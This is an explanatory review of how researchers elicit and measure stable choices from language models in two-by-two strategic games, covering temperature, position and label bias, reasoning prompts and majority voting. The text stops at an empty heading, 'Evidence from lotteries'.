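# Getting stable choices from language models in strategic games

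## One-word answers, simple games and what counts as a stable choice

In economics, a strategic game is a situation in which what each participant gains depends on the others' choices as well as their own. Researchers have used small games of this kind for decades to test how people cooperate, compete and coordinate. In recent years they have given the same games to language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, partly to learn how the models behave and partly because people now delegate decisions to them. Clear answers are hard to get because a model will often change its answer when someone repeats the question or lists the options in a different order, and the methods that make a model more consistent can also change which answer it gives.

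*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) uses a typical test. Foster tells the model that it is in a decision-making study with "another participant", that both will choose once and at the same time, and how many dollars each would earn in each of the four possible outcomes. The options have neutral names such as J and F, and the prompt ends by telling the model to reply with only the letter. Foster gave each version of the prompt to three open-weight models (models whose parameters are public) 40 times, in a fresh conversation each time so that no reply could influence the next.

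Suppose that 22 of 40 such replies are J and 18 are F. The model may have no preference, or it may lean slightly towards J. If the experimenter swapped the order of the options halfway through, the model may instead nearly always pick whichever comes first. To tell these explanations apart, we have to know how the model produces the letter.

### How a model produces one letter

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through the arithmetic in *The Token Not Taken*. The model's layers turn the text into a list of numbers for each position, and the list at the last position can carry information from everything before it. The model compares that list with a learned list for each token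 in the vocabulary, and a closer match gives a higher logit.

A formula known as the softmax then turns logits into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal give an example with four tokens, whose logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1 the top token has a probability of 0.637. With the same logits, its probability rises to 0.869 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at T = 2. The software then draws a pseudo-random number to pick a token in proportion to these probabilities. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so in practice the software takes the top-scoring token instead.

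If nearly all the probability falls on J and F, only the gap d between their logits matters, and the formula reduces to P(J) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T)). A gap of 0.2 gives J a probability of 0.55 at T = 1, or about 22 replies in 40, and 0.88 at T = 0.1. At T = 0, every reply is J.

Turning the temperature down can make a model's answers unanimous, but the unanimity shows only which letter was ahead, not by how much. In an early paper, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) set the temperature to 0 and asked for a single token. This is a reasonable way to get one clean answer per question, but it hides cases where two options were almost equally likely.

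### Immediate and reasoned answers

An immediate answer is a choice the model gives as a letter, with no text generated before it. The prompt has gone through the model's layers only once by then, so any comparison of the payoffs has to happen in that one pass.

A reasoned answer comes after the model has generated reasoning. The model still produces one token at a time, but each token joins the text, and the next pass takes it in. By the time the model reaches the final letter, it is scoring J and F against the original prompt plus several paragraphs of its own argument. In symbols, with r standing for a possible reasoning text:

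P(J | prompt) = Σᵣ P(r | prompt) × P(J | prompt, r)

Variation can therefore enter during the reasoning, before the model gives its final letter. If 55% of the reasoning texts end up arguing for J, and the letter always follows the argument, the replies split 55 to 45, just as they did when the model answered immediately. The full reasoning may also be unavailable. The commercial providers in Foster's study returned only summaries of it.

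The instruction that separates the two kinds of answer can be very short. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) changed only the last line of their prompts. One version asked for exactly one word, another told the model to think step by step and then give one word, and a third let it reason privately, hidden from the opponent, before answering. That line is part of the elicitation protocol, the full procedure for getting a choice. The protocol includes the wording, option order, permitted answers, reasoning instruction, sampling settings and readout. The readout is the rule that turns the model's output into a recorded choice, for instance by searching the last sentence for a letter.

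### Four games

Most of the evidence comes from games with two players and two actions each. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used the payoffs below, which list player A's payoff first.

| Game | Payoffs | Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Both cooperate: 3, 3. Both defect: 1, 1. One defects alone: 5 for the defector, 0 for the other | Both defect |
| Stag Hunt | Both Stag: 4, 4. Both Hare: 3, 3. One of each: 0 for Stag, 3 for Hare | Both Stag; both Hare; each plays Stag with probability 3/4 |
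| Battle of the Sexes | Both Opera: 2, 1. Both Football: 1, 2. Otherwise: 0, 0 | Both Opera; both Football; each plays their own favourite with probability 2/3 |
| Matching pennies | Same side: 1, −1. Different sides: −1, 1 | Each plays Heads with probability 1/2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which nobody gains by changing only their own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns a higher payoff whatever the other player does (5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if the other defects). Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation. The ranking of the outcomes defines the game, and the exact numbers vary between studies. For example, Herr, Acero and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?*, used 2, 0, 3 and 1 where the table has 3, 0, 5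 and 1.

The Stag Hunt has no such dominant action. Hare always yields 3, while Stag yields 4 if the other player also chooses Stag and 0 otherwise. Stag has the higher expected payoff only if the other player's probability of choosing Stag is above three quarters, so opposite answers from two models may both be sensible, given different expectations of the other player.

In Battle of the Sexes, the players want to end up in the same place but disagree about where. The game has two obvious equilibria, one at each place, and a third in mixed strategies, where each player chooses at random with set probabilities. In the mixed equilibrium, the players fail to meet five times in nine and average a payoff of 2/3 each, less than either would get by always meeting at the other's preferred place.

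In matching pennies, the only stable choice is to mix Heads and Tails at random. Player A wins if the coins match and B wins if they differ, so for any pair of fixed choices the loser wants to switch. If B shows Heads with probability q, A earns an average of 2q − 1 from Heads and 1 − 2q from Tails. These are equal only at q = 1/2, and at any other value A can exploit B. Likewise, B can exploit A unless A shows Heads with probability 1/2, so a model that always gave the same answer would be easy to beat.

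### What "stable" can mean

When researchers call a model's choice stable, they may mean that the model gives the same answer each time they send the same prompt. This kind of stability is the easiest to check and, as the temperature example shows, the easiest to produce artificially.

A stable choice may also mean one that survives changes that should make no difference, such as the order of the options, their letter labels or the wording. Herr and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo a Stag Hunt in which A meant Stag and B meant Hare, and the model chose B, reasoning that Hare guaranteed at least 2 points. When they switched the meanings, the model again chose B, which now meant Stag, and again described it as the safer option, while noting that its worst case was 0 points.

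This sort of result can come from position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of where it is listed, or from label bias, a tendency to choose it because of the letter or word that names it. If A always comes first, researchers can't tell the two apart. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that when B was listed before A, the extra probability stayed with the letter A, which pointed to label bias in those models. The general remedy is counterbalancing, which means asking the same question with orders and labels swapped so that researchers can measure both effects and average them out. Foster used three pairs of letters, assigned each pair to the actions both ways round and listed the actions in both orders, which makes 12 versions of every question.

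A choice can pass both of those checks and still have nothing to do with the game, so stability can also mean that the choice responds sensibly when the payoffs change. If the reward for defecting alone in the Prisoner's Dilemma above falls from 5 to 2, cooperating becomes the best reply to a cooperator and the game becomes a Stag Hunt. A player who defected before now has a reason to reconsider. If the reward rises from 5 to 6 instead, nothing strategic has changed, so the sensible response is to make the same choice as before.

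In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, the journal version of the 2023 study, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) shifted the payoffs in Battle of the Sexes step by step from favouring one option to favouring the other. GPT-4 consistently chose the option that gave it the higher payoff, and switched when that option changed. GPT-3.5 did much worse in Herr and colleagues' tests. When it had to answer without reasoning and B was listed first, it chose B every time, whether B was the stag or the hare.

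### Measuring it

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, a study of choices between lotteries, give formulas for the first two kinds of stability. Let p be the share of repeated answers to one prompt that pick a given option. Then:

Decisiveness = the mean, over prompts, of max(p, 1 − p)

Order consistency = 1 − the mean, over questions, of (highest p − lowest p across orders)

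Decisiveness runs from 0.5, a coin flip, to 1, always the same answer. Order consistency is 1 when reordering the options changes nothing. Four imaginary players of the Stag Hunt show how the measures come apart:

| Behaviour | Share choosing Stag, both orders pooled | Decisiveness | Order consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Stag | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always the first option listed | 50% | 1 | 0 |
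| The first option listed, 78% of the time | 50% | 0.78 | 0.44 |

Three of the four have the same pooled share, but only one of those three chooses at random. Real models behave much like the lower rows. Foster tested Gemma 4 on a version of matching pennies whose payoffs favoured neither action. When the model reasoned before answering and played the role that wants to match, it chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies, and its pooled share was exactly one half. When it answered immediately, it chose the first-listed action 78.4% of the time across both roles.

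Small samples distort both decisiveness and order consistency. Ge and colleagues estimated p from ten repetitions at a temperature of 1. In ten flips of a fair coin, the larger side averages about 6.2, so a model choosing between two options at random would score around 0.62 for decisiveness instead of 0.5. Its order consistency would be near 0.82 instead of 1. With 50 repetitions, the figures are about 0.56 and 0.92. Ge and colleagues report that using 50 made little difference to their results, which is plausible because their models were mostly decisive, but ten repetitions are too few for a model that is close to indifferent.

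Neither formula takes the payoffs into account, so a model that answered "Stag" to every question containing the word would score a perfect 1 on both. In matching pennies, a high decisiveness score suggests a problem.

### What rests on the answers

These details matter more because people may use the games to judge how models would act outside the laboratory. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrote the standard two-by-two games as 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, including one in which a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. The 15 models tested chose actions that failed to serve the two parties' combined interests in 39% of cases. In the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. Readers may draw conclusions from these results about which models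 to trust in a crisis, but those conclusions are reliable only if the models' choices are stable, so Cobben and colleagues also measured how much option order and game-theoretic wording changed the results. Other researchers test whether an agent gives in to threats when it bargains on someone's behalf. Foster is concerned that if many people delegate their decisions to the same model, they inherit the same habits, and an opponent who learns those habits from one copy can use them against the rest.

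When a model's immediate answer differs from the one it gives after reasoning, researchers have to decide which to count as its choice. One view is that the reasoned answer is the real choice, because only then has the model had room to work through the payoffs. Another is that the immediate answer already reflects a preference, which the logits can show even when the sampled letters look random. The most sceptical view is that no choice exists independently of how the question is asked, so changing the elicitation protocol changes what researchers are measuring.

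## What lies behind answers that look random

A model that cooperates in about half of its replies may be nearly indifferent between the options, so that each reply is random. It may instead have a consistent bias, such as picking the first option listed, that averages out when the experimenter presents the options in both orders. Or its answers may not depend on the payoffs. Researchers need to know which explanation applies before they can judge whether reasoning has improved a model's choices.

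### Two models that both average 50%

Of the imaginary Stag Hunt players from the previous section, the one that flips a coin on every prompt and the one that always picks the first option both average 50% across the two orders.

If an experimenter always lists Stag first, a model that always picks the first option will seem to be reliably choosing Stag. Lowering the temperature could make a model that picks at random give the same answer every time, but it wouldn't change the first-option model, which already does so for a given order. In matching pennies, an opponent who knew the order of the options could beat the first-option model every time, but the random one only half the time.

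Neither pattern shows whether the payoffs affect the model's choices, so the experimenter has to change the payoffs to find out. In the Stag Hunt described earlier, a player who hunts a stag alone gets 0. If the experimenter raises that to 4 for both players, Stag earns 4 whatever the other player does and Hare earns 3, so neither caution nor kindness is a reason to choose Hare. If the model was splitting its choices because each option had something in its favor, it should now choose Stag nearly every time. If it still chooses Stag 50% of the time, it is not using the payoffs.

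A position habit and near-indifference can also occur together. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had 12 models choose between investments with different returns and risks. Moving an option within the menu could change the value a model attached to it, but this affected the choices only when the options were nearly equal. Listing order can therefore act as a tiebreaker, and a model that always takes the first option in one game may ignore order in another with a clearer answer.

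### Sixteen versions of two games

The 2024 experiments by Herr and colleagues show how much an average near 50% can conceal. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B, all long since surpassed, on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. The prompts called the actions A and B and left out the names of the games. They varied which letter came first, which letter carried the cooperative payoffs, and whether each player cared about its own points or the common gain. Two letter orders, two payoff assignments and four combinations of player goals gave 16 set-ups for each game.

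They ran every set-up 100 times with a prompt that asked only for an answer and 100 times with a chain-of-thought prompt, which told the model to reason step by step before choosing. For the immediate answers, they recorded the token with the highest probability, which removes most of the sampling noise. For the reasoned answers, they used temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, because chance can enter while the model is writing its reasoning.

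In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4o tended to choose whichever option was listed second. When answering immediately, it chose A 30.6% of the time and B 69.4% of the time if A came first, and A 75.0% of the time if A came second. It therefore chose the second-listed option in (69.4 + 75.0) / 2 = 72.2% of replies. A's average share across the two orders was 52.8%, which makes the model look indifferent between the letters. With reasoning, it still chose the second-listed option about 71% of the time.

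Even without this habit, the label average would prove little. Herr and colleagues swapped the payoffs between the letters, so A meant cooperating in half the set-ups and defecting in the other half. A player who always defected or always cooperated would therefore choose A exactly 50% of the time.

Cooperation rates are more informative, and the balanced design makes it possible to split them by order. Let C be the overall percentage of cooperative choices and F the percentage of choices that went to the first-listed option. Then:

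Cooperation when that option comes first = C + F − 50

Cooperation when it comes second = C − F + 50

For GPT-4o's immediate answers, C is 72.2 and F is 27.8. The model cooperated 50% of the time when the cooperative option came first and 94% of the time when it came second. The table gives the same calculation for all four models in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as rounded percentages.

| Model and answer type | Cooperated | Chose A | Chose first-listed | Cooperated, option first | Cooperated, option second |
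|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, immediate | 42 | 33 | 83 | 75 | 9 |
| GPT-3.5, reasoned | 42 | 54 | 53 | 45 | 39 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, immediate | 43 | 20 | 55 | 48 | 38 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, reasoned | 69 | 48 | 39 | 58 | 80 |
| GPT-4o, immediate | 72 | 53 | 28 | 50 | 94 |
| GPT-4o, reasoned | 60 | 47 | 29 | 38 | 81 |
| Llama-3-8B, immediate | 50 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 25 |
| Llama-3-8B, reasoned | 43 | 50 | 48 | 42 | 45 |

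Three of the models cooperated in 42% to 50% of their immediate answers, each for a different reason. GPT-3.5 mostly took the first option. GPT-4-Turbo chose the letter B 80% of the time, whichever action B stood for. The published averages are extreme enough to show that Llama-3-8B followed a rigid rule. When prompted to prioritise its own gain, it always chose A, and when prompted to prioritise the common gain, it always chose the first-listed option. Overall, it chose A 75.0% of the time, whether A meant cooperating or defecting. It therefore cooperated 50% of the time without choosing randomly or using the payoffs.

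With reasoning, GPT-3.5 still cooperated 42% of the time, but it chose the first option 53% of the time instead of 83%. Someone who looked only at cooperation would have missed this change. In the Stag Hunt, reasoning also weakened GPT-3.5's preference for the first option, from 84% to 58%, and GPT-4o's preference for the second, from 74% to 65%. But Llama-3-8B went from choosing the first option 75% of the time to choosing the second 60% of the time.

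Herr and colleagues also measured how much these biases affected accuracy by comparing set-ups where a model's bias favoured the right action with set-ups where it favoured a wrong one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, chain-of-thought prompting cut the difference in accuracy from 36.9 to 19.4 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and from 33.3 to 14.0 for Llama-3-8B. For GPT-4o the difference fell only from 36.2 to 31.3, and for GPT-4-Turbo it rose from 4.8 to 27.8. They concluded that chain-of-thought prompting is not a general solution.

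On a more favourable reading of the GPT-4-Turbo result, the model used the payoffs more when it reasoned, even if it used them badly. Without reasoning, it mostly chose B. With reasoning, it chose the cooperative action 67% of the time when that action was labelled A and 72% when it was labelled B, so its choices had begun to depend on which action each letter stood for. Herr and colleagues count this as a stronger "payoff bias", because under their rules cooperation was correct only when both players cared about the common gain, which was the case in a quarter of the set-ups.

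Under the rules used for the Stag Hunt, Stag is correct whenever the other player cares about the common gain, which is the case in exactly half of the set-ups. A perfect player would therefore also average 50% for each action, letter and position. Because pooled figures can make excellent play look like guessing, it makes sense to look first at the choices within each set-up.

When the researchers added the games' names to the prompt, GPT-4o's biases weakened. With reasoning, its cooperation rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 62.5% to 29.7%, close to the 25% their rules prescribe. The researchers suspect the model was recalling well-known solutions from its training data. That would make its answers steadier, but it wouldn't show that the model had worked through the payoffs.

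### Survey answers in 2023 and since

An earlier study found a starker result with survey questions. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave models 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. The paper's later version covers 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3. Some were base models, trained only to predict text, and others had also gone through instruction tuning, which trains them to act as assistants.

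The researchers read the probability of each answer letter and averaged it over different orders of the answers. They measured the spread with normalised entropy, which for k possible answers with probabilities pᵢ is:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ / log k

H is 0 when one answer has all the probability and 1 when every answer is equally likely. Among people, H varies widely by question. The population splits almost evenly on sex, but most people answer "No" when asked if they gave birth in the past year. After averaging, the base models had an H close to 1 on every question. Instruction-tuned models varied more, but their answers were closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4, the model most like the human population, was closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

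A model's answers can split evenly after averaging either because it chooses at random on each prompt or because it always picks the same letter. A model that always answers "A" scores 0 on any single prompt and exactly 1 once the researchers rotate the answers through the letters and average the results. The models tested seem to have included both kinds. Those with a few billion parameters or fewer favored "A" so heavily that they often gave little else, while the larger base models often had nearly even probabilities before any averaging.

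Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then varied letters and positions independently for a group of base models and found that the models generally favoured the letter "A" more strongly than the first position. They guessed that the models favoured "A" because it often begins an English sentence. When they replaced "B" with "I", another common opening word, small models favoured "I" instead. Using letters such as R, S and N reduced label bias somewhat but increased position bias. Neutral labels alone are therefore not enough, because a model that has lost one cue may rely more on another.

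Newer measurements show that repeated answers to a single prompt are often far from random. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o opinion questions, each with a short description of the person it should answer for. They ran 100 of these combinations 50 times each at a temperature of 1. The model gave the same answer all 50 times for 57% of the combinations, and in more than 90% of calls for 80% of them.

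Jang and colleagues link this to instruction tuning. In three model families, the tuned version was worse than its base version at choosing with stated probabilities. As they gradually added tuning's changes to Qwen2.5's base weights, the average probability of its top answer rose from 0.59 to 0.95. GPT-4o still varied its answers when they shuffled the options and rephrased the question between calls, so the variety came from the prompts rather than from sampling. This is compatible with the 2023 result, since a model can strongly favor one answer on every prompt and still split its answers evenly across option orders.

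Recent results are less consistent with the claim that models spread their answers more evenly than people do. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026), which tested Gemma 4, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.8, reports an entropy of 1.24 bits on a six-item questionnaire when the prompt described no particular respondent, compared with 2.20 for real people and a maximum of 2.32. About 60% of the answers fell on the midpoint of the scale. On ten questions compared in *SocioBench* (2025), Llama-3.3-70B's answers were more concentrated than those of the human respondents, while Qwen3-32B's were more even.

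Decisiveness also differs greatly between models. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) found that, on business, economics and medical questions, Gemma 3 27B was completely certain in about 90% of cases, while models such as Olmo 3.1 32B and Mistral 3.2 24B were certain in only 20% to 30%. Randomness therefore has to be measured for each model individually.

### How much order still matters

On questions with a right answer, the order of the options now makes little difference to the best models. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct option through positions A to D across a large general-knowledge test and measured the gap between each model's best and worst accuracy. When models answered immediately, the gap was 12.1 points for the largest Qwen3 model, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Adding "Let's think step by step" cut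 the gap to 2.7 points for Qwen3 and 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4 but left it unchanged for GPT-5.2. The gap shrank for six of the eight models tested.

Strategic choices are less stable than answers to the knowledge test. Cobben and colleagues found that models lost an average of 10.5 percentage points when the options in coordination games were shuffled, although GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet lost only 3 to 6. In Foster's November 2026 results, Gemma 4 still followed listing order in its immediate answers, while Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 tended to choose particular letters. This difference between games and the knowledge test fits Buchanan and Foster's finding about near-indifference. When a model can tell which answer is right, option order has to overcome a strong preference, but in a game the model's preference may be weak.

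### A diagnostic procedure

Four tests, run in the following order, separate most of the explanations.

1. **Repeat the identical prompt.** Use a fresh conversation each time and keep the temperature fixed. This measures decisiveness and shows how much answers vary when nothing has changed.
2. **Swap the order.** Let each action keep its label. If the model now chooses the other action because that action has moved into the favoured place, it has a position bias.
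3. **Swap the labels.** Let each action keep its place. If the choice follows the letter, the model has a label bias.
4. **Change the payoffs.** Make one action better whatever the other player does, without making it worse for the other player, as in the altered Stag Hunt above. Then make a change that should not matter, such as adding the same number of points to every outcome.

| Repeats of one prompt | Order swapped | Labels swapped | One action made clearly better | Likely explanation |
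|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 50–50 | Still near 50–50 | Still near 50–50 | Moves to the better action | Near-indifference, with chance settling each reply |
| Near 50–50 | Still near 50–50 | Still near 50–50 | Still near 50–50 | Guessing without using the payoffs |
| Nearly unanimous | Switches action | Same action | Moves to the better action | Position breaks a near-tie |
| Nearly unanimous | Switches action | Same action | Still follows position | Position bias that overrides the payoffs |
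| Nearly unanimous | Same action | Switches action | Still follows the label | Label bias that overrides the payoffs |
| Nearly unanimous | Same action | Same action | Moves to the better action | A stable choice that depends on the payoffs |
| Nearly unanimous | Same action | Same action | Never moves | A fixed attachment to one action, perhaps to its name |

Models often mix these patterns, so testing every combination of order and label is safer than making one swap at a time. Researchers who make single swaps could easily miss that Llama-3-8B chooses A under one instruction and the first option under another. With open-weight models, they can also use the logits to separate preference from the effect of position.

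We need repeats of the same prompt to interpret the swaps. Suppose that sampling alone makes a model pick its favourite of two actions only 80% of the time. Two replies to the same prompt will then differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), so a 32% rate of changed answers after a swap is no evidence of position bias. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the answer choices changed small models' results on 25% to 30% of questions from the US law school admission test, but about as many went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The paper attributes these changes to random variation. For frontier models, shuffling changed the results on between 0.5% and 6.2% of questions.

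A model may also react to almost any edit. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave nine models survey questions with the options reversed, and also with typos that people read past. Every model's answers shifted significantly after at least some of these typos. Including a harmless typo in the procedure helps to show whether a model is responding to order in particular or to edits in general.

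Sample size limits how small a difference these comparisons can detect. With 40 replies in each order and a choice rate near 50%, a difference of less than about 22 percentage points could easily be due to chance. With 400 replies in each order, the threshold falls to about 7 points.

Studies differ in how they handle the order and labels of options. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) draws a random pair of letters for each trial and a random order for each round. This protects the average from position and label effects, but researchers still have to break the results down by order and letter to learn what produced it. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) randomises the order on every run and then tests whether a model's answers are spread evenly over the positions. Both a model that ignores order and a model that guesses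 will pass this test. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) always listed A before B and never swapped the labels, and acknowledges this as an unresolved question about its results.

*Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) shows why these checks should come before any theory about what a model prefers. Kang measured Qwen3-4B's token probabilities on pairs of yes-or-no questions. The set-up passed every technical check Kang had specified in advance, yet the probabilities were close to 0 or 1 for 17 of 18 pairs, and swapping the labels changed several of the conclusions.

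Researchers who compare answers a model gives immediately with answers it gives after reasoning have to run the tests on each kind separately, and the model has to generate new reasoning for every repeat of the second kind. If they reuse one reasoning text, they measure only how reliably the model turns a finished argument into an answer letter.

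## The case for asking for reasons before the choice

On one view, a model's real choice in a game is the one it reaches after reasoning. An immediate answer may come from a misread payoff or a habit of taking the first option, and researchers can't tell which from an answer that is only a letter. If the model writes out its reasoning first, a reader can check whether it read the payoffs correctly. Reasoned answers should also be a better guide to how an agent will behave when it bargains or buys on someone's behalf, because it will usually reason before it acts.

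### What writing adds to the computation

In the Stag Hunt described earlier, a careful player has to work out the 75% threshold above which Stag is the better choice, estimate how likely the other player is to choose Stag, and compare the two. A model that answers immediately has to do all three steps in a single forward pass. A model that reasons first can write "Stag needs more than a 75% chance", and every later pass can use that figure instead of working it out again.

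Two theoretical papers make this more precise. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) studies transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision. Without written steps, such a network can't solve problems that require many operations one after another. With T written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T simple logic gates can solve. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that a chain of reasoning adds little power if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, and adds more if it grows in proportion to the input's length.

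These results are about what happens as problems get larger, and a two-by-two game never has more than eight payoffs, so they don't show that a model needs to write anything down to play the Stag Hunt well. Current models can also do a fair amount without written reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that GPT-5.5 succeeds half the time without written reasoning on tasks that take a person about three minutes, and that this task length doubles roughly once a year. Comparing four payoffs takes most people less than three minutes. The computational argument is therefore stronger for larger games, or for long chains of "what will they expect me to expect", than for the small games that most studies use.

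### Six ways to ask

Consider a prompt that describes the Stag Hunt in neutral terms:

> You and another participant will each choose J or F once, at the same time. If you both choose J, you each earn $4. Anyone who chooses F earns $3, whatever the other person does. If only one of you chooses J, that person earns nothing.

The experimenter can then finish the prompt in several ways:

| Protocol | Final instruction | Text generated before the choice |
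|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | "Reply with J or F only." | None |
| Reasons, then answer | "Think through the game step by step. Then write J or F on the last line." | A full argument |
| Answer, then reasons | "Write J or F on the first line. Then explain your choice." | None |
| One-sentence reason | "Give your main reason in one sentence. Then write J or F on a new line." | One sentence |
| Mathematical reason | "Give a brief mathematical argument. Then write J or F on a new line." | Some arithmetic |
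| Hidden reasoning | "Reply with J or F only," with the model's reasoning mode switched on | An argument the experimenter may never see |

The second and third instructions are easy to confuse because both produce a letter and an explanation. But a model generates text in order, so an explanation that follows the letter cannot have influenced it. The explanation may still be accurate, but the letter would have been the same without it.

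The request for an explanation could still affect the choice, because it is in the prompt before the model chooses. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that made step-by-step prompting popular, tested reasoning placed after the answer and found that it did about as well as no reasoning. Newer models seem to behave differently. In *Post-Reasoning* (2026), Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria told 13 models to answer immediately and then justify the answer. This improved accuracy over the usual way of asking in 99 of 117 combinations of model and benchmark. On one school mathematics competition, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy rose from 19.8% to 28.7%.

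Asking a model to justify its answer afterwards also seems to affect the answer itself. When Sin and colleagues asked for a justification after the answer, average accuracy on graduate-level science questions was 35.9%, compared with 32.6% when they asked for a summary instead. They suggest that a model that will have to justify its answer does some of the relevant computation while producing it. These questions had known solutions, so the result doesn't show that the same instruction would improve play in a game. It could easily change play, though, so "answer, then reasons" is a separate protocol from asking for an immediate answer alone.

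Putting the reasons first lets them affect the choice but doesn't guarantee that they will. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), removing the written reasoning changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset.

### One-word replies after hidden reasoning

Many current models generate private reasoning before they reply, and an instruction to answer with one letter affects only the part the user sees. Researchers can't tell from the letter alone whether the model reasoned first, so they have to record whether the reasoning mode was on and, where the provider lets them set it, the level of reasoning effort.

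*Can LLMs Coordinate?*, an informal experiment published online, used the format to test five reasoning models (GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) on 75 short prompts. Each model had to reply with a single string and scored a point for every other model that gave exactly the same one. All five answered "7" when asked for a number between 1 and 10. When asked for an animal, Grok answered "llama" while the others answered "dog" or "cat". GPT-5 did best, matching an average of 1.84 of the other four models per prompt.

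The one-word replies don't show whether the models were thinking about each other or simply giving the most common answer. In an excerpt of hidden reasoning that the author posted, Claude described the task as a coordination game and looked for a "Schelling point", an answer that people converge on without communicating, although the instructions hadn't used the term. This is good evidence that the model understood the game, but weaker evidence that reasoning improved the answers, since the experiment had no condition with reasoning switched off. "7" is a popular choice anyway, so the models might have matched just as often without thinking about the other players.

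### Taking the majority of several reasoned answers

Self-consistency is a method for dealing with the variation between one run of reasoning and the next. The experimenter samples several independent pieces of reasoning at a temperature above zero, records the final answer from each and keeps the most common one. In symbols, if yᵢ is the answer from sample i:

ŷ = the answer y that maximises Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = y]

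The bracket equals 1 when sample i gave answer y and 0 otherwise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites an older result in which Google's PaLM-540B solved 56.5% of a set of school mathematics problems with one chain of reasoning and 74.4% with a vote over 40 chains.

Suppose that a model's reasoning ends in J 60% of the time and in F 40% of the time. With 11 samples, J wins if it gets at least six votes:

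P(J wins) = Σₖ₌₆¹¹ C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.753

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the 11 samples say J. The vote turns a choice that comes up 60% of the time into one that comes up 75% of the time. That is a big improvement for ten extra samples, but one vote in four still goes to F. Getting close to certainty takes either a stronger preference or many more samples:

| Chance that one reasoned answer is J | J wins a vote of 11 | J wins a vote of 101 |
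|---|---|---|
| 55% | 63% | 84% |
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 80% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Someone who sees only the winner can't tell these rows apart. "J" could come from a model that chose J in all 11 samples or from one that split six to five, and the 60% model splits six to five, one way or the other, in 37% of votes. The simplest remedy is to also report the share of samples that agreed with the majority, as in "J, with 7 of 11 votes". *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) uses this share to measure consistency.

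Voting also strengthens whatever produced the 60%. If the model leans towards J because J is listed first, a vote over 101 samples will nearly always pick J, or F if the experimenter swaps the order. The experimenter has to counterbalance the order across samples or hold a separate vote for each order.

The usual justification for voting doesn't carry over to games very well either. In mathematics, the right answer can win the vote even if the model reaches it only 30% of the time, because the wrong answers tend to be scattered over many different numbers. In a game with two actions, if 30% of the samples choose the better action, the other 70% choose the worse one, and taking more samples makes the worse action more likely to win. Even outside games, Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, report that the majority often misses a correct answer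 that is already among the samples. And in a game like the Stag Hunt, where the better action depends on the other player, the vote identifies the conclusion the model reaches most often, which is not necessarily a good one.

### Evidence from lotteries

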